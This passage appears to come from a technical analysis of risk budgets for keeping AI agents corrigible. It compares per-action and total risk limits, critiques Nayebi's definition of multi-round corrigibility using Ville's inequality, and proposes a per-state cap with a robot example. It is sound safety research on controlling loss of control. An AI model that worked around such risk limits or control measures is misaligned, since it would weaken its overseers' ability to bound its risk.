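Limits on single actions are easier to check. If no action may carry a risk above 0.01%, the total over 100 actions stays below 1%, and the agent needs no record of the risks it has already taken. However, as with slack at each junction, this rules out an action with a 0.5% risk even when every other action carries no risk.

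Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds includes a rule of this type. No action may raise the expected loss of control above what it would be if the agent did nothing. If the meter can never fall below 0, Ville's inequality gives a much better bound than the one in the paper. The probability that the meter ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ, however many rounds there are. For example, a meter that starts at 0.01 has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 0.5.

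The definition limits the meter to between 0 and 1, but the meter's update formula enforces only the upper bound. The rule also has the same drawback as a strict safety priority. In the model, a risky action raises the meter on average and doing nothing does not, so whenever the meter is below its maximum, the rule forbids every action with any such risk.

A designer could instead carry a limit on the total and add a looser cap for each state. The robot's total limit might stay at 1%, with a cap of 5% in any one hall. A limit on the total alone lets a rare branch receive an almost unlimited allowance, and the cap would prevent this. On the icy bridge, the robot could just meet a cap of 5% but not one of 4%, so the designer would still have to know the worst state the agent might reach.
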